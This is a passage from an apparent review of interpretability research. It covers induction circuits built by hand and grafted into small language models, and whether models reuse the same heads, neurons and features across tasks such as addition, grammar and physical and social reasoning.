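1. Three heads in the first layer copy each token's identity into a reserved part of the residual stream.
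2. The first MLP block adds the same constant vector at every position.
3. Two previous-token heads use the constant to attend one position back, and copy that token's identity into a second reserved part.
4. Four induction heads look for a position where the second part matches the current token, and copy the token found there.

The third step depends on how the model represents position. It splits the query and the key, the two vectors that a head compares, into 32 pairs of numbers. It rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, and each pair has its own speed. If the content of the query and key is constant, the attention score depends only on the distance Δ between the two positions:

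```
score(Δ) = sum over pairs p of  A_p · cos(θ_p · Δ − φ_p)
```

Here θ_p is the speed of a pair, A_p is its strength and φ_p is a shift that the weights determine. For the eight fastest pairs, the researchers set φ_p equal to θ_p, so that every cosine is largest at a distance of one token. The twelve slowest pairs hardly rotate over short distances, so they can subtract a nearly fixed amount from the score. If F(Δ) is the total from the fast pairs, the researchers chose this amount to be F(2), which gives

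```
score(Δ) ≈ F(Δ) − F(2)
```

For a single fast pair with a speed and strength of 1, F is 1 for one token back, 0.54 for two and −0.42 for three, so the scores are 0.46, 0 and −0.96. This pair alone would score well again seven tokens back, because it would have turned almost a full circle. Pairs with different speeds all peak together only at one token back.

The induction heads instead match mainly on the slow pairs, because they have to find a token wherever it occurred. The four hand-built heads already had prefix-matching scores of 0.74 to 0.81 before any training.

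After 30 million words of English, the model with the hand-built circuit had a median perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for the baseline. Without any earlier training, it had gained 102 per cent of the donor's advantage over the baseline. An induction circuit is therefore enough to explain the donor's entire lead at this stage. Better-scaled starting weights are unlikely to explain the hand-built model's gain, since the researchers kept the scale of the hand-written weights close to that of random ones. The graft may have fallen short because its heads had developed alongside parts of the donor that it left out, rather than because those parts held knowledge of English.

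This is the kind of intervention that reading (c) requires. But the only measure was perplexity, which an induction circuit lowers directly by predicting repeated names and phrases, so the experiment can't separate this benefit from any help the circuit gives in learning other skills. In the long runs, the English donor was still about 4 per cent ahead after 100 million words, but the part-of-speech donor had no lead left. The way the lead faded suggests that much of it came from predicting repeated text. If the circuit had greatly sped up the learning of other skills, more of the lead would probably have remained after the baseline formed its own induction heads.

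### Why the order reverses at 300 million words

An early induction circuit helps only until the baseline develops one too, which happens quickly because ordinary text is so repetitive. The English donor's lead then almost disappears. Shuffle-Dyck gives a smaller advantage that does not depend on induction heads, and some of it seems to last longer. After 300 million words, the longest-trained Shuffle-Dyck donor had a perplexity of 32.2, compared with 32.9 for the equally trained English donor and 33.2 for the baseline. The Shuffle-Dyck donor did better than the English donor in all three runs.

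The reversal depends on this one Shuffle-Dyck donor, trained on 100 million words. The four with less training ended between 33.0 and 33.5, about level with the baseline. The experiment also stops before the billions of tokens at which Stern and colleagues found no remaining gain. But it shows that a ranking of first languages after one amount of English training can be wrong after another, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

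The circuit analysis also rests on limited evidence. The grafts and the hand-built circuit come from one English donor in one small architecture, tested after 30 million words. The circuit matches one preceding token and copies one token, so it explains how the model completes short exact repeats but not how it matches more loosely by meaning or role. The previous-token heads also depend on this particular position encoding. Fittschen and colleagues tuned the learning rates for the baseline, which may have put the donors at a disadvantage.

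They did not investigate what the Shuffle-Dyck donor contributes. It may contribute long-range retrieval, as Yamaguchi and colleagues propose, or a way of counting what is still open, which Shuffle-Dyck rewards more directly. Grafting the heads from the bracket phase would help decide between these explanations. Researchers would also need to compare k-Dyck with Shuffle-Dyck in the same models to find out whether recursion adds anything, because only k-Dyck requires brackets of different types to nest.

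## Shared components and separate neurons (2025–2026)

The grafting experiments followed one circuit in one small model, so they don't show whether a finished model needs the same parts for unrelated skills, as reading (a) proposes. Answering that requires comparing the circuits for many tasks, not just two similar ones like the name and colour tasks, which shared 78 per cent of their heads. Since 2025, researchers have compared larger and more varied sets of tasks, and their results seem to conflict. Those who count whole attention heads and MLP blocks report that tasks share many of them, while most of those who count neurons report that tasks use largely separate ones.

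### Six tasks at two levels of detail

Li and Subramani compared six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task with two names, a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, easy school science questions, and hard school science questions.

Patching hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would take far too long, so they estimated the effects instead. Each prompt had an altered twin with a different answer, such as the same sum with other numbers. A part's score was

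```
score = (change in its activation between the two prompts)
        × (sensitivity of the answer to that activation)
```

They used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which calculate the sensitivity differently. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10 per cent of parts with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the parts they selected for at least half of the prompts.

They then measured two properties. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter from one prompt to the next. It is specific if removing it hurts its own task more than removing another task's circuit would. The specificity gap is the difference between these two losses of accuracy, in percentage points:

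| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (EAP-IG) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency (RelP) | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (EAP-IG) | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap (RelP) | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Consistency here is the share of a typical prompt's important parts that belong to the task's circuit. Component circuits are highly consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Neuron circuits have low consistency, but the few neurons that recur across a task's prompts matter much more to that task than to the others. The low consistency fits the earlier finding that models do arithmetic with many narrow rules, since different sums use different rules.

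The circuits found also depend heavily on the method. With EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where overlap is the number of units two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. But the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the *same* task had an overlap of only 0.23. It is therefore risky to conclude much from which units belong to any one circuit, although both methods show the same contrast between components and neurons.

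### The parts that all six tasks share

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Each circuit contained between 16 and 28 of the model's 28 MLP blocks. If these blocks had been chosen at random for each circuit, only about three would have appeared in all six, compared with the 14 observed.

Li and Subramani measured where the three heads attend from the end of the prompt. One puts 76 per cent of its attention on the token that starts the text, where heads often attend when no other token is relevant to them. Another puts 74 per cent on the body of the prompt, more than almost any other head in the model, and favours the words that matter for the task, with 34 per cent of its attention on the digits in addition and 47 per cent on the names in the name task. The third divides its attention between the start token and the body,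 where it favours the letters of multiple-choice answers.

The head that finds the digits and the names looks like a good candidate for a general mechanism, although the evidence consists of attention patterns on 16 prompts per task. These patterns don't establish what the head copies or whether it is an induction head. The blocks are even harder to interpret. Li and Subramani suggest that the blocks may store knowledge or put tokens into a form that later parts of the model can use, but did not analyse them further.

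As they warn, here too a shared part need not mean a shared algorithm. Addition and science questions have no obvious procedure in common, yet their component circuits overlap. A block may be necessary for every task simply because the model produces poor text without it.

Addition had some components of its own. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani took only the components that mattered for every prompt and separated those in both circuits from those in just one. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the shared components lowered accuracy the most.

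### Forty-six tasks in four domains

The strongest evidence for the modular account comes from larger models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. They grouped the tasks into four domains that neuroscientists say depend on separate networks in the human brain: language, physical reasoning, social reasoning and formal reasoning, which included arithmetic, logic and computer code.

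Each problem was again paired with a similar one that had a different answer. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", while "The key on the table" calls for "is". Another pair contrasted a rubber duck, which floats in the bath, with an iron chain, which sinks. Han and colleagues scored the MLP neurons in much the same way as Li and Subramani, but only at the last token of the prompt. They kept the top 0.1 per cent for each task, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

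Two tasks from the same domain overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average, and two from different domains by 3.0 per cent. Since the sets were the same size, this means tasks in the same domain shared roughly 23 per cent of their top neurons, and tasks in different domains about 6 per cent. When the researchers used a program to group the tasks by overlap alone, the groups largely matched the four domains.

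They then intervened. While a model worked on one task, they took the top neurons for another task and gave them the activations they would have had on the twin problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. The losses by domain were as follows:

| Neurons from | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
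|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 is weighted toward formal reasoning, which accounts for about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally would give 19.1. For social reasoning, the difference between the two losses was not statistically significant.

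The intervention removes a neuron's contribution, but it also pushes the model towards the wrong answer by using activations from the twin problem. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to their average values in one model, the loss within formal reasoning fell from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the loss within physical reasoning fell from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses in other domains were smaller still, so the separation remains, but most of each large drop came from the misleading activations.

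### Shared words, answers and templates

Tasks in the same domain tend to use the same words. Physical problems mention materials, and social problems mention people and feelings, so neurons that respond to vocabulary could produce the same grouping. Han and colleagues tested this by also grouping the tasks by prompt similarity and scoring how well each grouping matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78, compared with 0.39 for the best measure of sentence meaning and 0.12 for counts of shared words. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after they adjusted for each kind of similarity, though the effect was weakest after adjusting for sentence meaning.

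As a second control, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which handles the language tasks well but fails at reasoning. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. They take this as a sign that the finer grouping depends on being able to solve the problems. This control for vocabulary is weaker than it seems, because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to a problem and its twin. If the changed word hardly affects a model, the model's neuron scores are weak evidence of how it would represent that word.

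Neither control accounts for tasks that share the same type of answer. The similarity measures used the prompts, but the scoring took place at the last token, just before the model answers. The answer is a number in most arithmetic tasks and an emotion in several social ones. A neuron that raises the probability of all numbers would therefore count towards many arithmetic tasks even if the model worked out each one separately. Seven physical tasks and three social ones also begin with two solved examples in the same format, which could increase the overlap between those tasks for reasons unrelated to physical or social reasoning.

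### Grammar and the uses of language

Results in smaller models were less tidy. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested a distinction between formal and functional competence that Mahowald and colleagues had drawn from neuroscience. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, for example by making a verb agree with its subject. Functional competence is using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation.

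Hanna and colleagues tested five tasks of each kind on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between components that kept at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when activations from altered prompts replaced everything else. If models had a language network like the one many neuroscientists describe in people, the circuits for the formal tasks should have resembled one another and differed from the rest.

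The circuits for different tasks overlapped little. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. The connections that all the circuits shared ran almost entirely between MLP blocks, from the bottom of the model to the top, and the researchers call them an "MLP backbone". Leaving out these connections reduced most circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

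Hanna and colleagues did find the divide with a different measure. They ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured how much of the full model's performance it kept, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.11 for a formal circuit on another formal task and 0.14 for a functional circuit on another functional task, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 across the divide. These scores are low, but when the researchers used them to group the tasks, all five formal tasks fell into one cluster. The separation was clearer when they repeated the analysis with whole components and with neurons.

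Overlap counts every shared connection equally, whereas running the circuit gives more weight to the connections that matter most. Two grammar circuits could therefore share a few crucial connections and differ in hundreds of minor ones. This may also explain part of why the results differ from those of Han and colleagues, who kept only the highest-scoring neurons.

In Llama-3 8B, Hanna and colleagues also looked for the circuit behind an extra task close to pure copying, in which the model repeats the last of four random tokens after two solved examples. This circuit overlapped little with any other, but slightly more with four of them. Three of the four are for tasks with the answer in the prompt (the indirect-object task, the colour task and a task about which object is in which box), as one would expect if they shared a copying mechanism. The fourth is for naming categories ("Roses are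 a type of"), where the model cannot copy the answer. All four circuits are large, which could account for much of the pattern.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

An overlap of 3 per cent sounds negligible and one of 56 per cent sounds large, but both depend on the size of the circuits. Suppose that two tasks each use a share q of a model's units, chosen independently at random. Then

```
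units in both      = q²
units in either    = 2q − q²
expected overlap   = q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)
```

Han and colleagues repeated their comparison with larger and smaller sets of neurons, so their results can be set beside this formula. All figures are percentages:

| Share of neurons kept | Expected by chance | Different domains | Same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 2.4 | 12.8 |
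| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 10.2 | 14.1 |

At the main setting, the top neurons for tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times as much as chance predicts. Some of this overlap arises because the top neurons lie mostly in the middle and later layers. But even if every task drew its neurons from the same half of the layers, the expected overlap would only double, to 0.1 per cent. The four domains are therefore distinct, but some neurons matter in more than one of them.

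The separation between domains also fades as the sets grow. With 5 per cent of neurons, tasks from different domains overlap almost three quarters as much as tasks from the same domain. The effects of the interventions also become less specific to one domain. In Qwen2.5-32B, widening the sets from 0.1 to 5 per cent raised the loss in other domains from about 2 points to 17, and the loss in the same domain from 18 to 43. The most important neurons for a task are fairly specialised, while many less important ones are shared across tasks.

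The neuron circuits Li and Subramani identified also overlap modestly. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit had about 850 neurons and shared an average of 25 with another task's circuit. Random sets of the same sizes would have shared about nine.

The component overlap of 0.56 is weaker evidence of sharing than a simple comparison with chance suggests. Random circuits with a tenth of the components would overlap by only 0.05, but EAP-IG strongly favours MLP blocks, and there are few blocks to choose from. In the two Gemma models, a circuit had about 23 components, almost all of them blocks, and each model has only 26 blocks. Two random choices of 23 blocks out of 26 would overlap by 0.79, and the observed overlap was about 0.8, so it shows little beyond the method's preference for blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the real circuits overlapped by about 0.35, compared with roughly 0.16 for random circuits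 with the same mix of heads and blocks, so the tasks share more components than the mix explains.

Hanna and colleagues' circuits contained between 0.7 and 3 per cent of the connections. Circuits of that size would overlap by at most 1.5 per cent by chance. The median overlap was 11 per cent, at least seven times the level expected by chance, though they describe it as low.

### The same features in different contexts

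Neurons may not be the right unit either, because one neuron can take part in many unrelated patterns. Some researchers train a second network to extract "features", recurring patterns of activity that are often easier to interpret. When Li and Subramani repeated their analysis of Gemma 2 2B with features, the circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits but had a tenth as many units. They were still inconsistent for most tasks, with the exception of addition, where consistency rose from 4 per cent with neurons to 41 per cent with features.

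Addition is also the best example of features that serve several contexts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced circuits of features in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Parts of its addition circuit work like entries in a table: one feature responds to a number ending in 6 together with one ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. They found cases where very different contexts used the same addition circuitry. They also found features that respond to the same meaning in several languages. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model does. On this measure, sharing grows with model size, whereas the overlap in heads shrank with size in the preliminary comparison of GPT-2 models.

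*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a group of neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers for several kinds of question. For example, when asked which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February.

The model represents each number as positions on several circles, like the hands of clocks with different numbers of hours. Each circle records the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, and the neurons add the remainders separately. For 6 + 8:

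```
circle of 2:     0 + 0 = 0
circle of 5:     1 + 3 = 4
circle of 10:    6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4
circle of 100:   6 + 8 = 14
```

The small circles cannot distinguish 14 from 4, but the largest can. Goodfire's researchers suspect that the large circle is imprecise, so the small ones help to separate 14 from its neighbours. Individual neurons specialise in particular circles, and they respond in very similar ways to plain sums and to questions about days and months. When the researchers changed the sum inside the model, the month it named changed to match. They had to amplify the circles to many times their natural size to get this effect, and they acknowledge that this leaves the account incomplete.

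This is stronger evidence for a shared algorithm than an overlap between circuits, because it shows what the neurons compute in each task. It also partly reconciles two descriptions of arithmetic. A rule such as "the result is even" or "the result ends in 8" is a position on the circle with period 2 or 10. Some of the narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in related Llama models may therefore be parts of one adder that other tasks also use.

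### Why both pictures can hold

Tasks can share a block without sharing neurons, so the results for components and for neurons don't contradict each other. A study of larger units supports this. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) grouped sections of the weights of Llama 2 and two related models by the skills they supported. The groups did not match categories of human cognition, and training only the group associated with a skill gave no clear advantage over training random sections.

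How researchers define a module can also determine in advance whether skills appear to use separate neurons. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models by the texts that activate them most strongly, and required every neuron to belong to exactly one group. The groups can help show what neurons respond to, but they can't be evidence that skills use separate neurons, because the method doesn't allow groups to share them.

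The 46-task study counted only MLP neurons, which is its most important limit for the general-mechanism hypothesis. Induction heads are attention heads, so Han and colleagues did not test them, and neither did Li and Subramani in their neuron circuits. The name task, whose circuit in GPT-2 consists of attention heads, shows that a neuron count can miss a mechanism altogether. When Li and Subramani removed the neuron circuit for this task, accuracy did not change, but removing the component circuit clearly reduced it.

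Scoring only the last token also misses previous-token heads, which act earlier in the text, and any neurons that prepare words for later use. Comparing twin problems misses whatever stays the same between them, since a part whose activation doesn't change gets a score of zero. For example, the constant MLP output that previous-token heads needed in Fittschen and colleagues' models would score zero.

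So the same model could use a few heads to find and move information in every domain, and different neurons to work out what the information implies. If so, the neuron results would support the modular account of knowledge and calculation without being evidence against induction heads. This would also fit the quantization model, which describes many separate skills.

### What a decisive test would measure

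The comparisons so far don't separate the subject of a task from the operation it requires, as a test should. Han and colleagues' formal tasks differ from their social ones in both. A better design would require the same operations in every domain. Given "Ravi dropped a rubber duck into the bath", researchers could ask a model what Ravi dropped, which it can copy, or whether the object floats, which it must infer. Given "Ali gives orders to Wei", they could ask who receives the orders or who is the boss. Code and grammar allow similar pairs of questions.

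Researchers would then score attention heads and neurons together, at every position, and remove each group that matters for one kind of question. If copying depends on a general mechanism, removing the heads used for copying in physical problems should also damage copying in social problems and code, but do much less harm to inference about floating and sinking. On the modular account, the damage should stay within physical problems. The random controls should come from the same layers as the removed group, because units drawn from anywhere in the model are too weak a comparison.

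That would settle whether the tasks need the same parts. Researchers would have to move activations between tasks to find out whether those parts run the same algorithm. They could insert the internal sum from "6 + 8", at its natural strength, into a question about months and see whether the model answers "February". They could also check whether a copying head passes the same tests for induction in every domain. The evidence so far suggests that heads group mainly by operation and neurons mainly by subject, apart from shared components such as the adder.
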